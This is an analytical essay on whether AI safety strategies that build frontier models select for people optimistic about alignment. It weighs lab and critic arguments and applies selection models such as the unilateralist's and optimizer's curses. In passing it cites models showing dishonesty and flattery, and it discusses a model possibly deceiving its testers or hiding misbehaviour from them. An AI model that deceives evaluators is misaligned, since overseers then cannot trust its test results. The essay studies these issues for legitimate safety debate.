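# Do AI safety strategies that build frontier models select for optimism about alignment?

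## The worry and the terms needed to judge it

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The frontier-building strategy is to found, join or strengthen a frontier lab, hoping to make AI safer from inside. Some people who believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have adopted this strategy. Its critics say that it appeals mainly to people who already think alignment can be solved, and that working at a lab makes them more optimistic. If the critics are right, the people who work most closely with advanced AI would tend to be optimistic about alignment whether or not the facts justified it.

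Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) uses a chess analogy to explain the difficulty of alignment. A grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves, but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. People who supervise a system more competent than they are are in the novice's position. Developers see faults in current models, such as dishonesty and flattery, and try to correct them. But some problems may appear only once a system understands its place in the world well enough to deceive people, so correcting today's faults doesn't guarantee that developers will succeed later.

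### Why people who feared AI decided to build it

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. Legg once put the probability of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". OpenAI was founded in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledged funding, according to *Deep Learning Revolution (2012-2020)*, an online history of the field. Its founders included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever. Shortly before the founding, Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The New York Times, in a summary reposted by the newsletter Ben's Bites, described DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as founded by the people most afraid of AI, who concluded that they should be the ones to build it.

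Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Fortune that the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). Some also said that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei played a part. Most early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers to humanity. The company now has more than 5,000 employees and trades on the Nasdaq.

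The case for building frontier models in order to make them safe rests largely on the claim that some safety research requires them. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers have to watch how those methods change as models grow. It also argued that if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, repeated much of this to a United States Senate forum in his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023). He added that access to somebody else's model is not enough, because research on a model's inner workings and on its training requires developing the systems in-house.

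Supporters of building frontier models also argue that a leading company can set an example of careful practice, share evidence of danger that governments will believe, and support regulation. Anthropic calls the hoped-for result a "race to the top". Its 2023 statement also concedes that safety-motivated research may speed up the arrival of the technology the researchers fear.

### The worry, step by step

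*Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives one of the bluntest versions of the criticism. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. They say they spoke to many of the future lab leaders before the companies existed, that people who grasped the threat "simply didn't start AI companies", and that those who did start them had found some way to convince themselves that all would be well. The same selection happens in ordinary business, where people who overrate a venture's chances are more likely to attempt it. Their testimony about the founders is first-hand, but they oppose what the companies are doing, and they offer much of their account of the founders' psychology as a guess.

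Laid out as an argument, the worry has three steps:

1. The frontier-building strategy makes sense only if alignment is tractable, meaning that added work can raise the chance of solving it in time.
2. People who fear AI and believe alignment is tractable therefore found and join labs, while people who share the fear but not the belief go elsewhere.
3. Membership then strengthens the belief, through colleagues, salary and pride in the work.

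Each step can fail even if the others hold. The first has some support from observers who are neither employees nor outright opponents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) opens with a passage by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. He argued that Anthropic looks great to anyone who thinks the problems are hard "but within the range of what Anthropic's approaches can solve", and that for anyone who thinks the problems go well beyond that range, the situation looks grim whichever company leads. This describes how a person might judge the company, but does not show what a person must believe to work there. Anthropic has said since 2023 that alignment might prove essentially unsolvable and that its job would then be to raise the alarm.

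The second step is weaker than it looks, because people can take these jobs for reasons that don't require any view on whether alignment is tractable. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe an engineer who expects disaster, thinks quitting would hardly change the odds, and enjoys the money and status in the meantime. Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, recalls a lunch at which someone said that everyone was there out of worry about existential risk. A teammate answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it.

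Even if all three steps hold, the belief may be true. Doctors who think a disease is treatable are more likely to specialise in it, and the disease may well be treatable. But the filter makes their agreement weaker evidence, because a thousand specialists who chose the field because they were hopeful do not provide a thousand independent judgements that the disease is treatable.

### Three beliefs that pass for optimism

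"Optimism" about AI commonly covers three separate beliefs. The first is a risk estimate, which is a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The second is a belief about tractability, which is how much the chance of solving alignment in time can rise with more work. The third is comparative trust, the belief that one's own lab will act more responsibly than its rivals. The worry is about tractability, and much confusion comes from answering it with risk estimates.

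Leila, an invented engineer, puts the probability that AI causes human extinction at 20%. For simplicity, we can assume she expects extinction if and only if nobody solves alignment in time, so she gives alignment an 80% chance. She thinks a thousand more researchers with access to frontier models would raise that chance to 90%. Leila is badly frightened, but she is also optimistic in exactly the sense relevant to the worry, because she believes the kind of work a lab offers could halve the danger.

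If Leila instead thought the extra thousand researchers would raise the chance only from 80% to 80.1%, her risk estimate would still be 20%, but she would lose her main reason for doing alignment research at a lab. A low risk estimate also doesn't imply high tractability. If she put the risk of extinction at 1% because she expected ordinary product testing to be enough, more work could lower that risk by at most one percentage point.

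Comparative trust gives Leila a separate reason to join. Suppose she expects that if her chosen lab closed, less careful rivals would hire its staff and win its customers, raising the risk from 20% to 23%. She could then think that keeping the lab open lowers the risk by three percentage points, even if its alignment research achieved nothing.

The distinction matters when interpreting real estimates of the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at between 10 and 25 percent. A former head of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team gave a range of more than 10 and less than 90 percent. These figures rebut the charge that lab leaders see no danger, but not the charge that labs attract people who think the danger is fixable, because Leila would give a similar number. Kaplan's statement to the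 Senate forum is more relevant to the second charge. He wrote that interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network into steps that a person can follow, was a very difficult problem but that "we are optimistic that it is tractable".

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, shows that one person can hold the three beliefs to different degrees. His risk estimate was high, his hope for alignment modest, and his comparative trust in Anthropic fairly strong. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave AI a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future and said that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence. The most promising plan he could construct depended on getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem, and working it out in detail had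 made him more pessimistic. Yet he felt worse about a world without Anthropic than about one with it, and more comfortable working there than at some of its competitors. He did have some belief in tractability when he joined, since he expected his own work, on the document that sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, to do some good.

Comparative trust is common enough that critics treat it as the labs' standard defence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) described AI company leaders in general as admitting a sizable chance of disaster but saying that they cannot stop the race and can run it more safely than the competition. A commenter on the LessWrong post *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* said that ordinary employees often hold a version of this view. They think their company's survival lowers the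 risk, because it will use its influence for good policy and adopt cheap safety measures that a rival would not bother with. The commenter was unsure how wrong they were.

### Four ways insiders could come to differ from outsiders

Suppose a lab's employees put the chance of solving alignment in time at 80% on average, and outsiders who study the subject put it at 60%. Four processes could produce that gap, alone or together.

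Entry selection is a difference in belief that recruits had before they joined. For example, two graduates may be equally afraid of AI. One thinks researchers can find and fix the faults of today's models and apply the lessons to later ones, so he applies to a lab. The other thinks the problem won't be solvable for decades and goes to work on an international treaty. The lab has gained an optimist without anyone changing their mind.

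Selective exit also changes the average opinion, because people with one view leave more often. If a team has six hopeful members and four doubtful ones, and three of the doubters resign, the hopeful share rises from 60% to 86% even though no one has changed their mind. Jacob Coxon, for example, is a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, but a single resignation barely changes an average over thousands of people.

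Membership change is the change in a person's beliefs caused by working at a lab. Some of it comes from evidence, and the rest, called persuasion, comes from incentives, identity or the people around them. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) gives an example from Vendrov's first weeks at the company. Anthropic's alignment research did not make sense to him, and he could not see how its methods would carry over to far stronger systems. But his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders took criticism well, and he knew he tended to like his own grand theories too much. "I swallow my doubts", he wrote. By December he still felt that the company was not doing what mattered, and he still could not win the arguments. This is one junior employee's recollection, years later, of a company of about forty people. Any effect that his colleagues' brilliance and companionship had on his beliefs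 beyond the effect of their evidence counts as persuasion, but the label is hard to apply because taking able colleagues seriously is often sensible.

Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to the summer of 2026, described pressure on a different belief, that others cannot be trusted to lead. If that belief is the company's reason for pushing ahead, thinking better of others makes its staff less comfortable with their own work. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, reported not having seen the full extent of this motivated reasoning until after leaving. Such reasoning raises comparative trust and can leave beliefs about tractability unchanged, so a survey that asked employees only for their risk estimates would miss it.

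Learning is the other part of membership change, and it comes from evidence an impartial outsider would also accept. For example, an employee may grow more hopeful after seeing unpublished results in which a safety method that failed on last year's model works on this year's much stronger one. An outsider who saw the same results would grow more hopeful too. The results could as easily be discouraging, and then learning would make insiders more pessimistic than the public. Carlsmith made this distinction before he started his job. He acknowledged that a company can be an echo chamber and planned to stay in touch with people who held other views, but he declined to promise that nothing he learned would move him closer to his new colleagues' views.

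The four processes can leave the same twenty-point gap in a survey, but they call for different corrections.

| Source of the gap | What a listener should do | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Entry selection | Treat insiders' agreement as one school of opinion, and ask people who declined to join | Recruit qualified people who doubt that alignment is tractable |
| Selective exit | Count the views of those who left along with those who stayed | Find out why doubters leave, and fix what drives them out |
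| Persuasion | Give more weight to what people thought before they joined | Weaken the pressures, for instance by making dissent and departure affordable |
| Learning | Move towards the insiders' view, and ask to see the evidence | Publish the evidence, or show it to outside reviewers |

Misjudging the source of optimism at frontier labs can lead to error in either direction. A listener who attributes it all to persuasion ignores what the best-informed people have found out. Attributing it all to learning means accepting their biases along with their data. Labs can make the same mistake about themselves. If a lab hires only people who are already hopeful, inviting critics to lecture may expose it to every objection and still leave it with nobody on staff who holds one.

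## Does the case for working at a frontier lab require believing alignment is tractable?

People who publicly defend working at a frontier lab usually give several reasons, and some of those reasons hold even if nobody can solve alignment. The worry about frontier labs, by contrast, starts from the premise that joining one makes sense only to people who think alignment is tractable. Three published defences are detailed enough to check premise by premise: Anthropic's 2023 statement of its core views, Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, and 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from an organisation that advises people who want to do good with their careers.

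### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic did not commit to one view of how hard alignment is and instead described three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are already largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI system does much of the rating by applying written principles. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system far more capable than they are, so they should not build one.

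Anthropic gave itself a different job depending on how hard alignment turns out to be. If alignment is easy, its research mostly speeds up the benefits of AI and reduces lesser harms. In the intermediate scenario, it finds safe ways to train powerful systems and spreads those methods. In the pessimistic scenario, it gathers evidence that safety methods cannot prevent a catastrophe and will "sound the alarm" so that governments and other institutions can stop the development of dangerous AI. Anthropic added that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, and that it should assume it could be in one unless it has good evidence otherwise.

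Only the intermediate job requires alignment to be tractable. It is also the main one, because Anthropic expected safety research to matter most in intermediate scenarios and to do little to reduce the risk in pessimistic ones. An employee who thinks alignment is hopeless can still work at the lab to help sound the alarm, but must believe that the lab can get evidence outsiders can't and is willing to publish it even if that hurts its business. The employee must also be fairly optimistic that governments are willing to act on that evidence.

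Getting the evidence may be hard too. Anthropic pointed out that a model that passes even very demanding tests could be safe or could be deceiving its testers, and it hoped that researchers could eventually use interpretability to tell the two apart. So raising the alarm depends on some technical success, though a smaller one than solving alignment. Someone who thinks researchers can learn to detect deception, but not to prevent it, still has a reason to join a lab.

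The record on whether Anthropic would act on a warning is mixed. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, the company promised to pause if its models were about to reach a new level of capability and it lacked adequate safeguards for that level (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Firstpost reported that the new version dropped the promise to pause, and that the company gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons. Nine months later, Dario Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed some training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The pessimist's reason for working there depends on the company being willing to stop, which would cost it much more than a delay.

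Amodei treats tractability as a premise. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", a passage that Lifland (2026) quoted and disputed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. In the same essay, he argued that the size of the risk depends on choices made by the people who build AI, so the question is how to build it as well as whether to (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). That argument works only if careful building can make AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

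Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagrees with Amodei mainly about time. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he expects an international agreement would be necessary. A person can share Lifland's view that alignment is solvable and still doubt that a lab can solve it before someone builds superintelligence.

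Amodei has also given reasons that don't depend on tractability. Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued that declining to build AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. Both points could appeal to someone with no firm opinion about alignment research, but not to someone who thinks any superintelligence will kill everyone, whoever builds it.

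### What Carlsmith's decision rested on

Carlsmith bases his argument on eight useful things that a frontier company is unusually well placed to do. Two are alignment research, done first by people and later mostly by AI systems. The other six include setting good industry norms, publishing demonstrations of alarming behaviour in models, supporting regulation and pauses, and telling the public and officials what is going on. These remain valuable if alignment is hard, and warnings become more valuable the harder it is. He judged that such benefits outweighed Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, although he was less sure than he wanted to be. He was also wary of any benefit that would require Anthropic to give up a lot of money.

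Carlsmith treated whether Anthropic does good and whether he should work there as separate questions. An employee generally strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful company does harm by default. But a particular job there may still do good. He thought that some people he knew were doing good inside institutions much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. If he is right, proof that a lab does net harm would not show that every job there does.

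Some critics think that people worried about AI should work to restrain its development from outside the companies. Carlsmith supports restraint. He wrote that in a wiser world nobody would let any company build superintelligence with today's knowledge, and that the only viable excuse for trying is that somebody else will do it anyway. He still gave two reasons for working at a lab. The first is that somebody has to do the safety research that a pause would buy time for, which assumes that alignment is tractable given enough time. The second is that labs can make restraint more likely by sharing evidence of danger and backing regulation. This reason doesn't require alignment to be tractable.

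The case for Carlsmith's own job, helping to write the document on how Claude should behave, depends more on alignment being tractable than his general argument does. He acknowledged the objection that most of the danger comes from systems that disobey such documents, since writing "do not take over the world" is much easier than building a system that complies. If nobody can make a superhuman system follow instructions, better instructions won't help. Carlsmith gave the objection some weight but took the job anyway. He expected to learn a great deal there and said he would leave if he came to think it was a mistake.

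### What 80,000 Hours tells applicants

In its guide, published in June 2023 and substantially revised in August 2024, 80,000 Hours gives its verdict on lab jobs as "it's complicated". It recommends roles aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as alignment research, policy work, designing a company's safety procedures, and information security. It thinks people in those roles can reduce risk even if their employer increases it overall. The case for doing alignment research depends on alignment being tractable, but the case for security work doesn't, because keeping thieves from copying a powerful model is useful whether alignment is easy or hard.

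80,000 Hours thinks that most other jobs at a lab, including sales, fundraising and human resources, mainly hasten the arrival of more powerful AI. It advises readers to avoid them unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about the company being a force for good. This advice relies on comparative trust, the premise that Zarkesh came to see as partly motivated reasoning. The advice is stricter than in the first version, where 80,000 Hours thought that many jobs advancing AI capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm.

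The guide also counts as a benefit the skills, contacts and reputation that people gain at a lab and can use elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a later page for lab employees, gives examples from OpenAI. Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance work, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Futures Project. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. None of this required believing that alignment was tractable, but the page invites readers to use the organisation's advice service, so it features successes.

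Another common argument is that somebody will fill the job anyway. 80,000 Hours considers this a weak excuse for harmful work. A company usually offers a job to the candidate it expects to do it best, so turning the offer down probably slows the work a little, and high salaries suggest that labs are short of talent. A commenter on Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024) made a more ambitious version of the argument. He thought that a worried employee does good by taking a place that an unworried one would otherwise fill, because colleagues' beliefs tend to converge. He extended this even to jobs that advance capabilities, since managers can easily dismiss a safety researcher's alarm as part of the job but would find it harder to dismiss an engineer's.

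The guide is not fully independent. It discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

| Premise | Who relies on it | Does it need alignment to be tractable? |
|---|---|---|
| Research on frontier models can make later models safe | Anthropic, Carlsmith, 80,000 Hours | Yes |
| A lab can find evidence of danger and warn the world | Anthropic, Carlsmith, 80,000 Hours | No, but the lab must speak up and governments must listen |
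| Insiders can help to bring about regulation or a pause | Carlsmith, 80,000 Hours | No |
| Somebody must protect powerful models from theft | 80,000 Hours | No |
| People can use what they learn at a lab elsewhere | Carlsmith, 80,000 Hours | No |
| A careful employee takes the place of a careless one | The commenter on Ellen's post | Only if the employee's care consists of better alignment work |
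| This lab is more careful than its rivals | Amodei, Carlsmith | Partly: careful building helps only if care can work, but readiness to stop helps regardless |

### A model of the choice

A calculation shows how much these other premises matter. Suppose alignment is easy, middling or hard. If it is middling, a safety-minded lab's research raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by 4 percentage points, because it finds and fixes problems that rivals would have missed. The research makes no difference if alignment is easy, because things would have gone well anyway, or if alignment is hard, because the research fails. The lab also speeds up AI development. If alignment is middling or hard, this lowers that chance by 1 point, because everybody has less time to solve the problem or agree on a ban. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

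The lab's net effect is then zero if alignment is easy, +3 points if it is middling and −1 point if it is hard. For someone who is unsure which is true, the expected effect is

3 × P(middling) − 1 × P(hard),

where P stands for the probability that the person gives to each case. The last column of the table adds half a point for benefits that don't need tractability, such as warnings and help with regulation.

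| Person | Easy / middling / hard | Research | Acceleration | Total | With other benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 20% / 50% / 30% | +2.00 | −0.80 | +1.20 | +1.70 |
| Pessimist | 5% / 15% / 80% | +0.60 | −0.95 | −0.35 | +0.15 |
| Strong optimist | 90% / 8% / 2% | +0.32 | −0.10 | +0.22 | +0.72 |

The moderate has by far the best reason to support the lab. Before counting other benefits, the strong optimist gains less than a fifth as much from it, because extra work achieves little on a problem they consider almost certain to be solved anyway. If people chose jobs by this calculation alone, labs would appeal more to people who think alignment is difficult but doable than to those who think it is easy.

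Some people hold views close to each position. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he used a scale by Chris Olah, a co-founder of the company, that compares alignment to inventing the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme, and P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science. Hubinger thought alignment could well be as hard as Apollo and was somewhat sceptical that it was as hard as P versus NP. In the comments, a reader who thought the problem was on track to be solved drew the opposite conclusion about jobs. He wrote that Anthropic's staff were doing a great job and should carry on, but that "the rest of us should go do something else".

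Someone can hold Hubinger's position and still be frightened. He stayed in his job, although in September 2026, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

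For a pessimist, the choice depends on the lab's other benefits. Without them, someone who gives easy alignment a 5% chance would need to give middling difficulty about a 24% chance for the lab to break even. With half a point of other benefits, they would need only about 11%. If those benefits were worth more than a full point, the lab would come out ahead even for someone certain that alignment is hard. The case for working at the lab therefore requires believing alignment is tractable only when the other benefits are small, and people who disagree about taking these jobs may be disagreeing about how much a lab's warnings and lobbying achieve.

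The calculation covers the whole lab, but an individual job can have a very different balance of research benefit and acceleration. If a role contributes its full share of the research benefit but only a quarter of its share of the acceleration, the pessimist's total before other benefits rises from −0.35 to +0.36 on the same scale. A fundraiser for the same lab might contribute a lot to acceleration and hardly anything to research.

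### The case against, and the replies

Ellen's post gives reasons to think the model is too favorable to safety research. Techniques that make a model do what people want also make it a better product. A company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic researchers, win over politicians and sell to customers. Managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to other work, and engineers may enlarge and connect their systems faster than safety researchers can learn to contain them. On this view, safety work inside a lab gives the company an excuse to keep scaling up. 80,000 Hours grants part of this, noting that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which many people count as an alignment technique, has arguably sped up the whole field.

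This objection is strongest if alignment is hard. Methods that remove visible faults may work well on today's models however hard alignment is, because people can still check what those models do. Jan Leike of Anthropic told the AI publication Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", since models aren't really superhuman yet (*No, alignment isn’t solved*). Hubinger likewise thinks that the misbehaviour found so far has been the easy kind, because the models did not hide it well. If later problems are much worse, executives and ministers could take early successes as a reason to continue when they should stop. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A research programme well suited to easy or moderately hard alignment problems could therefore do real damage if alignment turns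 out to be hard.

To include this in the model, suppose acceleration and false reassurance together do 3 points of harm if alignment is hard, rather than 1. The moderate's total before other benefits falls from +1.20 to +0.60. The pessimist's falls from −0.35 to −1.95, and adding half a point for other benefits no longer makes it positive. So if the critics are right about false reassurance, a pessimist needs much larger benefits of other kinds to justify working at the lab, while a moderate can still support it.

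The critics' other main concern is lost time. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* collects answers from 11 of the 22 experts the organisation asked about jobs that advance AI capabilities. One of them imagined that humanity could survive for five years after inventing human-level AI, and that some part of alignment would take 20 years to solve without such AI to study, or 10 years with it. Five years of studying the AI would then complete half the work, leaving ten years of work to do before its invention. Each year a lab brings the invention forward takes away one of those ten. The expert granted that some research gets easier once the systems exist, but thought this was a poor reason to hurry.

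Some critics also doubt that acceleration is harmless when alignment is easy. A developer racing a competitor could skip even simple precautions, or find that methods that worked on one model fail on a stronger one, when it is too late to correct the failure. If acceleration subtracts 1 point in the easy case too, the strong optimist's total before other benefits drops from +0.22 to −0.68.

Defenders of lab jobs reply that these arguments rest on contested premises about how hard alignment is. Critics often address their advice to anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously, but such a person can still think, like the moderate, that alignment is probably solvable with effort. Telling that person that AI is dangerous gives them no new reason to avoid working at a lab. The reply is fair, but the defenders' own premise is just as contested. Leike and Hubinger both say that nobody has yet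 tested alignment methods on systems smarter than people, so the results so far can't settle whether the moderate or the pessimist is right.

The other main reply came from another of the 80,000 Hours experts, who saw value in having people concerned about extreme risks throughout AI companies and thought that a few extra recruits could advance capabilities far less than commercial incentives already do. Ellen answered this kind of argument by treating the decision as a collective one. One person's refusal changes little, but if career advisers stopped recommending the labs, a community would learn that it might need to restrict the labs' work, and the labs would lose an endorsement. Ellen would rather see less talented people take the jobs. Ellen assumes that many people would change their choices together, while the expert treats everyone else's choices as fixed.

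Some objections don't depend on totals. 80,000 Hours thinks there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work even when somebody else would certainly do it. A person who follows that rule could accept the pessimist's +0.15 and still refuse a job that involves building the systems.

A positive total also shows only that the lab does some good, and applicants have alternatives. 80,000 Hours lists government institutes, think tanks and independent groups that test AI models, and says people outside the labs have many more promising ways to reduce the risk than they used to. A pessimist who could add 0.15 points by supporting a lab, and 0.40 by working on an international agreement, would sensibly choose the agreement. Labs could therefore end up with few pessimists even though the case for joining one doesn't strictly require believing that alignment is tractable.

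## How founding and joining can filter for optimists

A group can be too optimistic even if every member judged the evidence honestly and nobody changed their mind after joining. This happens when people who by chance overrate a project are more likely to start or join it. Economists and philosophers have modelled this effect in auctions, new businesses and scientific research. Their models give a rough idea of how strong the effect could be at frontier labs and what would weaken it.

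### When one favourable judgment is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, described situations where any one of several groups can start a project that affects everybody. In one of their examples, twenty countries have the technology to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the downsides and goes ahead, and the temperature drops for all twenty. If each group acts on its own judgment, such projects will start too often, and the problem gets worse as the number of groups grows. Bostrom and his co-authors called this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth, except that here every group is trying to do what is best for everyone.

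In the model, nobody knows the project's true value, which is negative if the project does more harm than good. Each group's estimate equals the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. A group goes ahead if its estimate is above zero.

Take a project whose true value is one standard deviation below zero, where the standard deviation measures the typical size of an error and the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. A group goes ahead only if it overrates the project by more than one standard deviation. The probability of this is

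p = 1 − F(1) ≈ 0.16,

where F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. Each group therefore has an 84% chance of correctly leaving the project alone. The probability that at least one of N groups goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With four groups, this is already about 50%. With ten it is 82%, and with twenty it is 97%.

The groups that go ahead overrate the project by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, putting its value at about +0.5 when it is really −1. The groups that decline underrate it by about 0.3. The errors average out to zero across all ten groups, so someone who asked all of them would get roughly the right answer, but someone who asked only the people running the project would hear that it was a good idea.

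Optimism among the people running a project does not show that the project is bad, though. If the true value were one standard deviation above zero, 84% of groups would go ahead, and they would still overrate it by about 0.3 standard deviations. Knowing that somebody started the project is only weak evidence of whether it is good. With ten groups, at least one almost always starts the good project, but at least one also starts the bad project 82% of the time. A person who thought the two cases equally likely should therefore move only from 50% to 55% in favour of the good one after learning that a group had gone ahead. The number of groups that considered the project and declined would be much more informative, but people who decide not to found a company rarely announce it.

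Groups that understand the problem can correct for it by requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before they act. In a version of the model where the true value varies around zero, Bostrom and colleagues found that the best threshold for each group is 0.54 when there are two groups and 1 when there are four. A LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that people often treat the curse as a flaw that afflicts any group, when rational agents can allow for it. Bostrom and his co-authors accept this in theory but doubt that people can do the calculation in practice.

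They also considered a majority vote among everyone able to start the project, which in their simulations works almost as well as knowing the project's true value. However, some people may be unable to start the project only because they once judged it a bad idea and so never built up the means. Leaving them out skews the vote towards going ahead. Any consensus among frontier labs that building advanced AI carefully is wise is skewed in the same way, because people who thought it unwise mostly don't run frontier labs.

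### Choosing between plans

A single person choosing between several plans faces a similar problem. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) showed that rational people with different starting beliefs tend to be overoptimistic about their own chances of success. People pick the action they think is most likely to succeed, so they are more likely to pick an action if they have overestimated its chances than if they have underestimated them. On average, they therefore expect too much of whatever they pick.

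The EA Forum's reference article *Optimizer's curse* illustrates this with three options that are all worth exactly zero. Someone estimates each option with an independent error whose standard deviation is one, and chooses the one with the highest estimate. On average, they will overrate their choice by about 0.85 standard deviations and underrate each option they turned down by about 0.42.

Suppose the three options are alignment research at a lab, campaigning for an international treaty, and a university post, and that all three are equally useful. People who join the lab will overrate lab research by 0.85. People who choose either of the other options will underrate it by 0.42, and the campaigners will also overrate treaties. So the filter affects critics of the labs too. A campaigner who says that alignment is hopeless chose a career partly on that judgment, and a listener who corrects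 only the lab employee's opinion will end up too pessimistic.

*Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies of this effect in students and managers. The participants expected too much of their choices because they did not account for being more likely to choose options they overestimated. Unlike theories of motivated reasoning, the theory behind the studies implies that people overestimate an option before they choose it. A recruit could therefore be too hopeful on the first day at a lab, before a salary or colleagues give them a motive to be.

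The initial error may also be hard to correct. According to Van den Steen's 2004 paper, people who have chosen in this way tend to credit their successes to their own choice and blame their failures on outside causes. *Skill or Luck?*, an earlier working paper by Van den Steen (2002), says that such biases hinder learning. For example, a founder might credit a well-behaved model to the lab's safety methods and blame a badly behaved one on a schedule forced by competitors. Both explanations could be true, but together they keep the founder confident in the methods however the models behave.

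### Evidence from people who start businesses

Researchers have much more data on the founders of ordinary businesses than on the founders of AI labs. *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, by Hogarth and Karelaia, describes a 1988 study by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg in which 81% of 2,994 entrepreneurs thought their own chance of success was at least 70%, and a third thought they were certain to succeed. Only 39% thought that businesses like theirs in general had at least a 70% chance.

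The entrepreneurs' hopes were high compared with how new businesses usually fare. Hogarth and Karelaia cite one estimate that 75% of new businesses do not survive more than five years. They cite another that about half close within four years, but that owners regard only two-thirds of those closures as unsuccessful, which gives a failure rate of about 33%. Even at the lower failure rate, the third of entrepreneurs who felt certain could not all have been right to feel that way unless they were unusually good at picking businesses.

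The study does not show where the entrepreneurs' confidence came from. Everyone in the sample was already an entrepreneur, so some may have become more confident after they started. People who doubted their prospects were mostly missing from the sample because they had not gone into business.

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) ran an experiment to test the role of overconfidence. Players decided simultaneously whether to enter a market that had room for only some of them. Entrants' payoffs depended on their rank, with the largest going to the top-ranked. The experimenters assigned ranks at random in one condition and by performance on a skill test in the other. Players knew which rule applied when they chose, but did not learn their ranks until the end.

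More players entered when their rank depended on skill. Most players forecast the number of entrants without bias, so they had not overlooked the competition. Camerer and Lovallo concluded that players overrated their own skill relative to everyone else's.

Hogarth and Karelaia dispute that conclusion. In a lottery, nobody has reason to expect better odds than anyone else, so when failure is expensive, many sensible people stay out. In a test of skill, some players have real but imperfect evidence that they are good at it, so it makes sense for them to enter. More people can therefore enter the skill-based market than the lottery even if players do not overrate themselves on average.

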